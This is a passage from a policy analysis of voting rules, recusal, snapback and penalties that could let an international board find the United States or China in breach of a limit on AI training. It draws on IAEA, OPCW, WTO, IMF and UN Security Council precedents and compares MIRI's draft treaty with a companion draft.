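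Russia's conduct had also changed, however. Invading a neighbour or shooting down an airliner is more serious than missing a disposal deadline. Countries often become isolated because of what they have done, so a vote against an isolated state may reflect the gravity of the offence as much as the state's lack of allies. The evidence in the MH17 case was also unusually strong, and the ICAO Council was answering a legal question that two members had a right to put to it. Governments that would have preferred to say nothing found it harder to do so there than in the Human Rights Council, where they could refuse to discuss Xinjiang.

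The chemical weapons case supports the rule least, since Albania and Libya were treated as leniently as the United States. The deficit case also needs qualifying, because ministers did find that France and Germany had excessive deficits and balked only when the next step would have brought a fine closer. A board may therefore be willing to state an obvious fact about a powerful member if doing so has few consequences.

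Six decisions by four bodies are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and three of the six involve Russia. The table also includes only cases that reached a vote or a negotiated text. Diplomats who expect to lose often drop a proposal before it becomes public, so powerful states probably escape adverse findings more often than the table suggests.

The firmest wording did not produce the best results either. The OPCW's 2011 decision did not declare the United States or Russia in breach. Both were already destroying their declared stocks under inspection, and both finished. The ICAO Council found Russia in breach, and the only result so far is an appeal. If the United States or China admitted exceeding a limit on training runs and offered to correct the problem under inspection, an AI board could reasonably copy the 2011 chemical weapons decision. A secret run that the government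 denied would look more like the Xinjiang case. The board would have a technical report, the accused government would lobby hard, and the result would depend on a few governments that would rather abstain.

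## Which voting rules would let a finding against the United States or China pass?

The voting rule determines whether those abstentions protect the accused state. The IAEA Board leaves abstentions out of the count, while on the ICAO Council an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Governments were already arguing about such rules in 1946, when the United States proposed that no country should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking an agreement on nuclear weapons.

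### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet veto

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on June 14, 1946. Under it, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and license and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, would stop making it and dispose of its stock. The treaty would set penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants.

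In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He argued that there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might be able to build a bomb within 12 months.

The Soviet Union replied five days later with a draft treaty to ban the bomb, which it wanted to conclude before working out the details of any control system. On December 30 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report based on Baruch's principles. The disagreement went beyond the veto over punishments, which Kihss (1946) called the only major point of dispute in the New York Herald Tribune. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home the same evening that the Soviet Union also objected because the plan did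 not put the control system under the Security Council and did not start with a ban on atomic weapons.

In February 1947, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko defended the veto in the Security Council, arguing that Baruch's rule broke Article 27 of the UN Charter and assumed that the great powers would be the first to cheat (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He had a point on the law, since Article 27 gives each permanent member a veto over sanctions. His second argument was weaker, because the great powers were the countries most able to build a bomb. He also had a practical reason to object, since the Soviet Union could count on only one other vote in the twelve-member commission.

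Gromyko accepted that the inspectors' organisation could decide by majority on inspections and other routine business, and he agreed that violators deserved punishment, but he wanted to keep the veto for the last step, the decision on sanctions. The IAEA ended up with a similar arrangement, with majority votes on findings and a veto over penalties in the Security Council.

A softer voting rule probably would not have persuaded the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko concluding, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given it up. But Baruch's demand gave Moscow a respectable legal reason to refuse, and an American or Chinese government that had already decided against an AI limit could use a strict voting rule in the same way.

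### Voting rules in use

An AI agreement could use any of seven common voting rules to decide whether a country has breached it, though not every body in the table uses its rule for that purpose.

| Rule | A finding passes if | Real user | Could the accused block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More members vote yes than no | IAEA Board | No |
| Two-thirds | Two-thirds of those voting, or of all members, vote yes | UN General Assembly (those voting); OPCW Executive Council (all members) | No |
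| Consensus | No member objects | NPT review conferences | Yes |
| Consensus without the accused | No member other than the accused objects | Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | No, but one friend could |
| Reverse consensus | At least one member wants it to pass | WTO | No |
| Weighted votes | States with a set share of the votes say yes | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Only with a large enough share |
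| Double majority | Enough states say yes, and they carry enough weight | EU Council, which counts states and population | Only if one of the two tests depends on it |

Under a two-thirds rule, the outcome can depend on whether abstentions count. The General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council in April 2022 by 93 votes to 24, and the 58 abstentions didn't count. The motion would have fallen 36 votes short if it had needed two-thirds of all 193 members. The OPCW's Executive Council requires two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41. In July 2020, its decision condemning Syria's use of chemical weapons passed with 29 votes.

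The IAEA Board's past votes provide a rough test. Every contested finding would have passed at two-thirds of those voting, even the one on Syria, which passed 17 to six. At two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, only the findings on Iraq and North Korea would have passed. Both findings on Iran would have failed, and the September 2026 decision to report Iran would have fallen one vote short. The sponsors might have lobbied harder if they had needed more votes, but a state that wanted protection would still benefit from insisting on two-thirds "of all members", because uncommitted governments could then help block a finding by abstaining, without having to defend the accused.

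Under plain consensus, any member can block a finding against itself. Excluding the accused state from the decision helps only if no other member will object on its behalf. The OSCE, a security body whose members include Russia, the United States and nearly all of Europe, can act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of OSCE commitments. It suspended Yugoslavia this way in 1992. The rule did not help against Russia in 2022, because Belarus, which had let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory, could have objected.

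The European Union has the same weakness in its procedure for members that seriously and persistently breach its values, because the leaders of all the other members must agree that there is a breach. Poland and Hungary both faced early stages of this procedure from 2018, and each promised to block a finding against the other. The United States and China could surely each find one member among several dozen that would do the same for them.

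Weighted voting can help or hinder a finding, depending on how the votes are shared out. The IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble, weights votes roughly by the size of members' economies. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes and China about 6%. Most decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, so the other members could in theory outvote the United States on whether it had broken the Fund's rules. In 2013 the Fund's board censured Argentina for publishing unreliable economic statistics.

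The IMF requires larger majorities for heavier penalties. Suspending a member's voting rights takes 70% of all the votes, and expelling a member takes a majority of the governors holding 85% of the votes. The United States is the only member with more than 15% of the votes, so it can block its own expulsion, though other members could still criticise it under these rules.

### Making the accused win the vote

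Drafters can also decide which side has to gather the votes. Under reverse consensus, a finding stands unless the accused persuades every other member to reject it. This is tolerable at the WTO because a panel of experts has already judged the case. In an AI agreement with no panel, the secretariat's report would in effect become the finding, and great powers would be wary of giving staff that much power.

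The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder version for challenge inspections, the short-notice inspections that one member can demand at a suspected site in another. Once a member files a request, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

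Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes in the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, the inspection goes ahead as long as nine other governments decline to block it. In the Human Rights Council, 17 of 47 members voted for a debate on Xinjiang, and the motion failed. The same share of support in the Executive Council would be more than enough to send inspectors.

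This rule covers only whether inspectors go. The Council still needs its usual two-thirds of all members to decide afterwards that the state has broken the treaty. An AI agreement could combine these two rules. In the case of the secret training run imagined earlier, the board might never reach a majority to call it a breach, but a minority could at least get inspectors on site.

In almost thirty years, though, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has publicly requested a challenge inspection. One common explanation is that governments fear inspectors will find nothing, which would appear to clear a guilty state. Another is that they fear the target would request an inspection in return. Both fears would be stronger if the target were the United States or China, so even a voting rule that is easy to satisfy might go unused against them.

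### An invented example: votes by computing power

States with the most AI hardware might demand a matching share of the votes. Suppose that an agreement has 35 members and divides 100 votes according to computing power. The United States gets 60, China gets 20, and the other 33 members share 20. These figures are invented, but the satellite organisation Intelsat began with a similar imbalance. When governments set it up in 1964, an American company, Comsat, held 61% of the votes. Other members disliked this, and the permanent agreement that followed capped any one member at 40%.

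A simple majority would let the United States decide every case alone, so suppose a finding needs two-thirds of the votes, or 67. The United States would then need seven votes from the smaller members to find China in breach. No coalition could find the United States in breach, because the other members have only 40 votes combined.

The obvious remedy is recusal, which bars the accused state from voting on its own case. If China is accused, 80 votes remain and a finding needs 54 of them. The United States has 60, so it can now pass the finding alone. If the United States is accused, 40 votes remain and a finding needs 27. China has 20 and the other states have 20 between them, so a finding needs China's support and at least seven votes from the others.

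Recusal therefore makes a finding against the United States possible, but it does not remove the imbalance. The United States could find China in breach on its own, while China would still need partners to make a finding against the United States. Beijing would be foolish to sign this, and recusal makes the bargain worse for China, because without recusal the United States would need seven votes from other countries.

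### The same accusation with one vote each

If each of the 35 members has one vote and a finding requires a simple majority of those voting, 18 votes are enough to pass a finding against either the United States or China when everyone votes. If 12 members abstain, as they did on Iran in 2005, 12 votes are enough.

Recusal hardly matters on this board, because removing one vote from the count lowers the number needed by one at most. If twelve members abstain and the accused votes no, a finding can pass by 12 to 11. If the accused has to sit out, the finding can pass by 12 to 10, and the accusers still need twelve votes. Recusal makes much difference only where a single vote can block a decision, as under consensus, or where the accused has a large share of weighted votes. Elsewhere the argument for it is mainly about appearances, which do matter when a board asks other governments to trust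 its judgement.

Recusal rules can also stop being followed if nobody enforces them. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, though not when it votes on sanctions. Permanent members have mostly ignored this rule for decades. An AI agreement would do better to exclude the accused state from the vote automatically, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections, than to rely on it to abstain.

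Giving each member one vote creates a different imbalance. In the invented example, 18 of the smaller members could find the United States in breach, even though together they might own a tenth of the world's computing power. American officials would complain that countries with nothing to limit were judging the country with the most to lose. That complaint would be partly fair, although those countries would also suffer if a dangerous system escaped control.

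A double majority could meet part of this complaint by making findings against the United States and China nearly equally hard to pass. Suppose a finding needs two-thirds of the computing votes and more than half of the states, with the accused excluded from both counts. Of the 34 remaining states, 18 must vote yes. The United States and China would each need 17 other states to find the other in breach. The 17 that joined China would also need to hold, together, at least seven of the smaller members' 20 computing votes.

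Under this rule, neither rival can be found in noncompliance without the other's vote. That may be acceptable, since the rival is the member most likely to vote yes. But if Washington and Beijing agreed to overlook each other's breaches, perhaps as part of a trade deal, the remaining members could not pass a finding against either.

### MIRI's draft: no finding without the accused's consent

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, published a complete draft agreement in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the secret-run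 example.

Article III of the draft puts an Executive Council in charge. The Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members". Each member can also veto decisions by the agreement's technical staff. The two can invite other countries to join debates without a vote.

Suppose China suspects an American data centre of noncompliance. Under Article XI, it notifies the United States, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If China is not satisfied, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Article X.3 requires the Council to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States must consent to the inspection of its own site. The United States must also approve the inspectors.

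If inspectors did find something, Article XI would have the Council determine whether there had been a violation. The article sets no voting rule of its own and does not exclude the accused from voting. On the natural reading, the draft's consensus rule would apply, so the United States would have to vote for a finding against itself, and China would have to do the same if the United States accused it. The draft never defines "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that judging a violation is a reaction and falls outside the consensus rule, but the draft would then have no voting rule for such a finding.

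The United States and China can find any other member in breach whenever they agree. So the draft applies the same training limit to everyone but exempts its two most important members from judgement, which has some of the same effect as the NPT's exemption for nuclear powers. Adding members to the Council, as the draft allows, would make this worse, because each new member would also gain a veto under consensus.

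Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting "underlying geopolitical realities". They argue that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, so it has to accommodate both countries' strategic interests. They also expect other powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. Keeping the Council small lets it change the rules quickly as the technology changes, and each government gives up as little autonomy as possible.

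They also expect the two powers to rely mainly on their own intelligence services. The technical staff must pass everything they learn, unfiltered, to both governments, which draw their own conclusions. On this view, a formal finding would add little, because China, the country that most needs to know about an American breach, would already have the evidence.

With only two voters, no rule works much better than unanimity. A majority vote also requires both to agree. If the accused has to sit out, the accuser judges the case alone, and the finding carries no more weight than an accusation. A board needs votes from third countries to produce a finding that the rest of the world would treat as independent.

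Requiring consensus restrains the developer when a government declares a training run, although it protects the suspect in a dispute over a secret one. Under Article IV, any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either side can stop it from starting. The draft could have treated inspections similarly by letting either power send inspectors unless both agreed not to.

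The paper describes its challenge inspections as based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the draft does not copy the convention's voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, while under the draft a single member's objection stops it. The paper also likens the draft's Council to "the NPT's Board of Governors", but the NPT has no such board. The Board of Governors belongs to the IAEA and decides by majority.

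The consensus rule also fits badly with the draft's timetable. Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days because they hope members will wait for the Council's ruling before taking "protective actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes. But a government has little reason to wait through a few days of talks if it knows the accused can then block the ruling, and this is also true of the two countries most able to carry out such strikes.

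### A draft that eight governments could use

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of its wording with MIRI's draft but has very different voting rules. It sets up a 15-member Executive Council made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten members elected by all the parties to represent the world's regions. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

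Eight votes would be enough to order a challenge inspection of an American or Chinese site. A finding that either country had broken the treaty would need only "a majority", and the text does not make clear whether this means a majority of all 15 members or of those voting. The quorum is ten, so if only votes cast count, six governments could find the United States or China in breach at a meeting of ten. A real treaty would have to settle which majority is meant, because the accused country would certainly raise the question.

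The draft has no recusal rule, but adding one would make almost no difference on this Council. A majority is eight votes whether all 15 members vote or the accused sits out and 14 vote. The ten elected members would decide most cases. The United States could expect support from Britain and France more often than not, and China could hope for Russia's, so either side would have to win over several elected members.

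*If Anyone Builds It* requires two-thirds of the Council to appoint or dismiss the agency's head, but only a majority to declare a violation. The Council may then require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions, including military ones. The US Senate seems very unlikely to agree that eight foreign governments could order the country to surrender its chips. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and expect governments to negotiate the details, so they may have left the voting threshold to be settled later.

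The voting rule would be difficult to correct later, however, because changing it requires an amendment, and a single state can block an amendment by rejecting it. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the rule it accepted at the start for as long as it remained a party.

### What Washington and Beijing might sign

MIRI's draft would be easier for both governments to sign, but it could never produce a finding against either. The website's draft could, which gives both a strong reason to refuse it. Under every rule discussed here, the more easily others can judge a great power, the less willing that power will be to accept the rule. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote.

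Great powers have nonetheless signed agreements whose rules could produce findings against them. The United States and China both accepted reverse consensus at the WTO and the three-quarters rule for chemical weapons inspections. The United States also agreed that a simple majority of the IAEA Board could find it in noncompliance with its voluntary safeguards agreement. In each case something limited the risk, such as the cap on WTO retaliation or the United States' freedom to choose which nuclear sites to list.

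American negotiators accepted one of the strictest inspection rules in any arms treaty when they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1998, however, Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right. The United States could limit an AI agreement in the same way, particularly for data centres that also do military work.

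A government that thinks its rival is more likely to cheat has reason to want a rule that makes findings easy to pass. The United States, for example, supported binding WTO rulings partly because it expected to bring many of the cases. If Washington and Beijing each believed that the other was more likely to run a secret training project, both might accept a rule that neither would choose if it expected to be accused. But each would have to keep believing this throughout the negotiations, while its own lawyers considered how the rule could be used against it.

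The most promising compromise is to set a different threshold for each step, as the IMF does for its penalties. Inspections could go ahead unless three-quarters of the board objected. A finding could need a simple majority of those voting, excluding the accused. Penalties could need a larger majority, or even the consent of both AI powers. Gromyko offered a similar compromise in 1947, with majority voting on inspections in return for a veto over sanctions.

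A great power might still refuse, because even if the board attaches no penalty to a finding, other governments could cite it when they restrict chip sales or impose sanctions. If the United States insisted on extra voting weight in return for accepting that risk, a double majority with recusal would be the least bad way to provide it. China would have a nearly equal chance of winning a case under that rule, but it would have a strong reason to stay out if votes were allocated by computing power alone.

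## What can follow a finding when the accused state holds a veto?

Even if a majority of an AI board found the United States or China in breach, the board might have no way to punish either. It could refer the case to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, but the accused state could veto any sanctions. The United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the Nicaragua judgment.

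The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors or board, so members take formal complaints straight to the Security Council. The first came in October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme on Ukrainian territory. Russia asked for a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained, several because they thought Russia's evidence too weak. The complaint deserved to fail, but any one of the three no votes would have blocked a well-supported complaint too.

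### The duty to abstain

The United States voted on a complaint against itself, although Article 27(3) of the UN Charter sometimes requires a party to a dispute to abstain. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), the requirement applies only when the decision is substantive and falls under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, or a related clause on regional bodies. There must also be a dispute to which the member is a party. Votes under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and the use of force, are exempt.

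An investigation arguably falls under Chapter VI, so the obligatory abstention rule could have applied in 2022. But Security Council Report counts only six Council members that have ever acknowledged the rule by not voting, and the only permanent members among them are Britain and France. The last to do so was Argentina in 1960, in a dispute with Israel over the abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. When Russia vetoed a Chapter VI resolution on Ukraine in March 2014, nobody in the meeting mentioned the rule. *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (Kato, 2025) notes that Russia's full-scale invasion has made the rule more relevant. However, the permanent members have little reason to revive it.

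In the secret training run case, the rule could at most keep the accused from vetoing an investigation or a call for talks. The accused would probably reply that no dispute existed or that the matter belonged under Chapter VII. Its friends would not be parties to the dispute, so Britain or France could still veto for the United States, and Russia for China.

### What the Council did after four referrals

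Permanent members often protect their friends as well as themselves. The Council's responses to four IAEA referrals depended heavily on those members' relations with the accused state and with each other.

| Referral | What the Council did | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | Asked it to stay in the NPT and comply with safeguards, without sanctions | Russia voted yes, China abstained |
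| Iran, February 2006 | Passed six resolutions by 2010, four of them with sanctions | Both voted for all six |
| Syria, June 2011 | Held a closed briefing and took no action | Both opposed action |
| Iran, September 2026 | Failed to renew a panel of sanctions monitors, then heard from the IAEA's chief | Both vetoed the panel |

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal that June after talks with the United States, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. These bilateral talks achieved more than the Security Council's request had. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

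The Iranian case of 2006 is the best evidence that referral can work. Russia and China wanted weaker sanctions than the United States did, but both voted for sanctions. Iran still did not comply with most of the Security Council's demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). By 2026, Russia and China had stopped cooperating with the West on Iran. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that observers already saw the referral as largely symbolic when the IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for access at a Council meeting on October 27.

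A veto can also weaken sanctions that the Council has already imposed. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Thirteen members voted to keep it and China abstained. The panel had recently reported on North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Russia could not end the sanctions alone, because they have no end date, but it could end the panel, whose mandate needed renewing every year. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN.

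### How snapback turned the veto round

The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 Iran deal tried to keep the veto from protecting a violator. Under Resolution 2231, the Security Council lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran broke those limits, the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, not on whether to bring them back. This procedure, called snapback, had five steps. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the full text that lists them.

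1. A country in the deal notified the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another.
2. If no Council member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
3. The Council had to vote within 30 days of the notification, and any permanent member could veto the resolution.
4. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions applied again after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decided otherwise.
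5. If the complaining country reported within the 30 days that the problem was resolved, the sanctions stayed off.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before the option was due to expire. On September 19, the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's term by six months lost by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

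Russia rejected this. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," its delegate told the Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. In a joint letter in October, Russia, China and Iran argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback by breaking their own commitments, and that they had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. The argument about standing had some precedent, because in 2020 the Council's president had rejected an American attempt to trigger snapback on the grounds that the United States had left the deal. But the Europeans had the better legal case, since they had never left and the resolution required only a notification from a participant. UN staff treated the sanctions as back in force.

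Governments that accepted the decision acted on it, and the European Union quickly issued the regulations its members needed, Iran Watch (2025) reported. Russia and China worked to stop the UN from enforcing it. The Council committee that oversees the sanctions had no agreed chair, and in April 2026 the two countries opposed updates to the sanctions list and rejected candidates for the expert panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The United States accused Russia of violating the restored sanctions by sending Iran attack helicopters in January, VOA reported.

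The day after the IAEA Board's September 2026 vote, Russia and China opposed a new push to reactivate the UN's Iran sanctions committee, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. A week later they vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate, although 11 Council members supported it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Snapback had restored the sanctions without Russia's and China's consent, but the Council still needed their consent to appoint monitors.

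### Could snapback apply to a permanent member?

Nothing in the UN Charter prevents the permanent members from accepting automatic sanctions against themselves. The Council could adopt a resolution that ordered a chip embargo on any state found in breach of an AI agreement, to begin 30 days after the finding unless the Council voted to waive it. Washington and Beijing would have to let that resolution pass once. After that, the accused state could not veto the embargo, and vetoing a proposal to waive it would only keep the embargo in place.

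Neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to accept a snapback mechanism that covers them both. Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 because it applied to Iran and allowed the Council to lift sanctions they had never much liked. The Council also declared in Resolution 2231 that the deal set no precedent for other states. If snapback covered the United States and China, each could veto any waiver for the other and so effectively decide how long the embargo on its rival lasted.

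Drafters could make the device more acceptable by requiring a finding from a board with several dozen members, rather than one participant's stated belief, which was enough in 2025. They would also need to give the monitors a permanent mandate and funding at the start, since the accused could veto any later renewal. Even then, an accused great power could deny that the embargo had ever begun, as Russia and China did on behalf of a friendly state and would surely do for themselves.

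### What the General Assembly can do

No country has a veto in the General Assembly. Since 2022 the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, and it did so on October 1, 2026, after the vote on the Iran panel. China's deputy ambassador blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the deal and American strikes against Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The procedure makes countries explain their vetoes in public but cannot override them.

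The Assembly can go further under a 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace, which lets it recommend collective measures when a veto keeps the Council from acting on a threat to peace. Any nine Council members can call an emergency session of the Assembly, because the vote is procedural and cannot be vetoed. The Council called one this way three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the Assembly deplored the invasion by 141 votes to five.

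In May 1951, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, the Assembly recommended that all states stop supplying China with arms, oil and other strategic goods. The vote was 47 to none, with eight abstentions, and the Soviet Union and its allies refused to take part. Western governments carried out the embargo through their own export controls, some of which already existed.

A similar vote over an AI breach seems unlikely today. In 1951 the UN had only 60 members, and the Beijing government did not yet hold China's seat. The UN now has 193 members, many of which depend on trade with China. The Assembly could probably criticise the United States more easily, as it did over Nicaragua, but American allies would ignore a recommendation to stop supplying the US. However, a chip embargo wouldn't need the whole Assembly's cooperation, because few countries make the essential equipment. A recommendation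 would give political cover to those that already wanted to act.

### Countermeasures and suspended rights

States can also respond on their own with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break a state's obligations but are lawful as a response to another state's breach. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a group of legal experts, published rules on when states may use them. The injured state must first ask the offender to comply and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end when the offender complies.

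Normally only an injured state can take countermeasures, and it may be hard to say which states a secret training run injures. Under the Commission's rules, if one state's breach radically changes the position of every other party, they all count as injured. Disarmament treaties are the usual example. An AI agreement could remove any doubt by listing what members may do after a finding and, as at the WTO, forbidding them to retaliate before one.

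The most obvious response to a forbidden training run is to start another. That would be proportionate, and the United States and China could each do it alone, but it would defeat the purpose of the agreement. Drafters should encourage responses that leave the limit in place, such as tariffs or a ban on the offending model in other members' markets. The European Union could impose such a ban on an American or Chinese company, at some risk of a trade war. Most smaller members have too little trade to make much difference, as Antigua found at the WTO.

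Suspending rights is simpler, because a body can do it by its own vote. The chemical weapons body took away Syria's vote in 2021, and Bashar al-Assad's government had still not met the body's demands when it fell more than three years later. An AI body could suspend the United States or China in the same way if its rules allowed it. Losing access to inspectors' reports on the other power would harm a state more than the embarrassment of losing its vote, but it would also remove one of the state's main reasons to stay in the agreement. A board should therefore probably suspend voting and committee seats first and let the state keep receiving information.

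### Penalties written into the agreement

An agreement can also fix the penalty in advance, so that it follows from the finding without another vote. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. An AI agreement could require a state to switch off the chips used in a forbidden run for the length of the run plus 30%, or about six and a half weeks in the five-week example. But the accused government would have to switch them off itself, and Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before its penalty could apply.

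A penalty that other countries carry out is harder to evade. Belfield's proposal to require countries to have certification to import advanced chips could be adapted into a form of snapback that bypasses the Security Council. Each certificate would last a year, and a state would lose it automatically after a finding of noncompliance unless a large majority of the board voted to let it continue. Exporting countries would have to stop deliveries to any state that lost its certificate.

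The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could impose most of this penalty on China. American companies design the leading chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them. South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory, Japan sells important materials and tools, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China since 2022, and the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell China its most advanced machines, so the threat of a ban would add little pressure. An agreement would first have to give China better access to chips that could then be withdrawn, just as the Council could restore sanctions on Iran only because it had lifted them.

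Some of the same suppliers could cut off the United States, whose companies rely on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, but they almost certainly would not. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, the Netherlands belongs to NATO, and ASML needs American parts. China could withhold rare earths, as it did in 2025, but that would look like one rival punishing the other, whatever the agreement called it. So a chip penalty written to apply equally to both countries would be enforceable mostly against China.

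Even a complete embargo would take effect slowly. The chips used for the forbidden training run would keep working for years, and the trained model would still exist. The embargo would mainly make it harder to build the next model.

### Is an unenforced finding worth having?

Defenders of findings argue that a finding gives other governments a shared fact to act on. Resolution 2231 didn't require a finding before Britain, France and Germany could bring back the sanctions on Iran, but France's delegate cited years of IAEA reports to justify the decision. A Dutch minister who wanted ASML to stop servicing machines in China would find it easier to cite an international board than a request from Washington. The minister would have to convince the company, the courts and parliament, and a finding would help with all of them.

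The response to Russia's 2024 veto supports this argument. Eleven countries set up a team to replace the North Korea panel because they thought a common account of the violations was worth paying for, even with no prospect of new UN sanctions. But all eleven are American allies or close partners, so their team's reports are easier to dismiss than those of the old panel, which included Russian and Chinese experts. A finding by a mixed board would have broader authority than their team's reports.

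Critics reply that a body loses respect if states repeatedly ignore it. At a meeting on the Iran sanctions in June 2026, Liberia's delegate warned the Council about allowing procedural disagreement "to become a substitute for action", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Colombia's delegate said the deadlock had already affected the Council's ability to act. Critics also argue that each finding without a penalty shows other members that they can break the rules with little consequence.

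A finding can also lead the accused state to restrict inspectors' access. The Congressional Research Service notes that two days after the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, Iran announced that it would stop applying the additional protocol, which had given inspectors wider access. In November 2025, Iran ended a two-month-old agreement on resuming inspections and blamed snapback and a new Board resolution. If the United States or China did the same, the other members could lose their best source of information without securing a penalty.

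The worry about access seems to me... more serious than the worry about respect.

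## Would a secretariat's report against the United States or China be believed?

Other governments will accept a finding as a shared fact only if they trust the report behind it. The United States or China would be the first to attack a report against it, and each has its own satellites, spies and experts to help. Each could also influence who leads the secretariat, who works there and how much money it has. The IAEA and the OPCW have both faced such pressure.

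### ElBaradei and Iraq

Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States said that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear weapons programme. It cited aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which it thought were for uranium centrifuges, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. On March 7, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme after three months of work. His staff thought the tubes were for rockets. They had also compared documents about a uranium sale by Niger with genuine letters from its government and concluded that the documents were fakes.

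Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began that week. An American-led team then searched Iraq and reported in 2004 that it had found no concerted effort to restart the programme.

ElBaradei's report helped the governments that opposed the war, though it did not change American policy. France, Germany and Russia cited the inspections when they argued for more time, and the United States and Britain abandoned a Council resolution authorising the invasion, partly because they lacked the votes. The report was credible because inspectors had visited the sites and other experts could check the forged documents themselves.

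The United States later opposed a third term for ElBaradei. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that American officials had listened to his phone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for grounds to remove him. But no rival candidate came forward, and in June 2005 the United States joined a consensus to reappoint him.

### The removal of José Bustani

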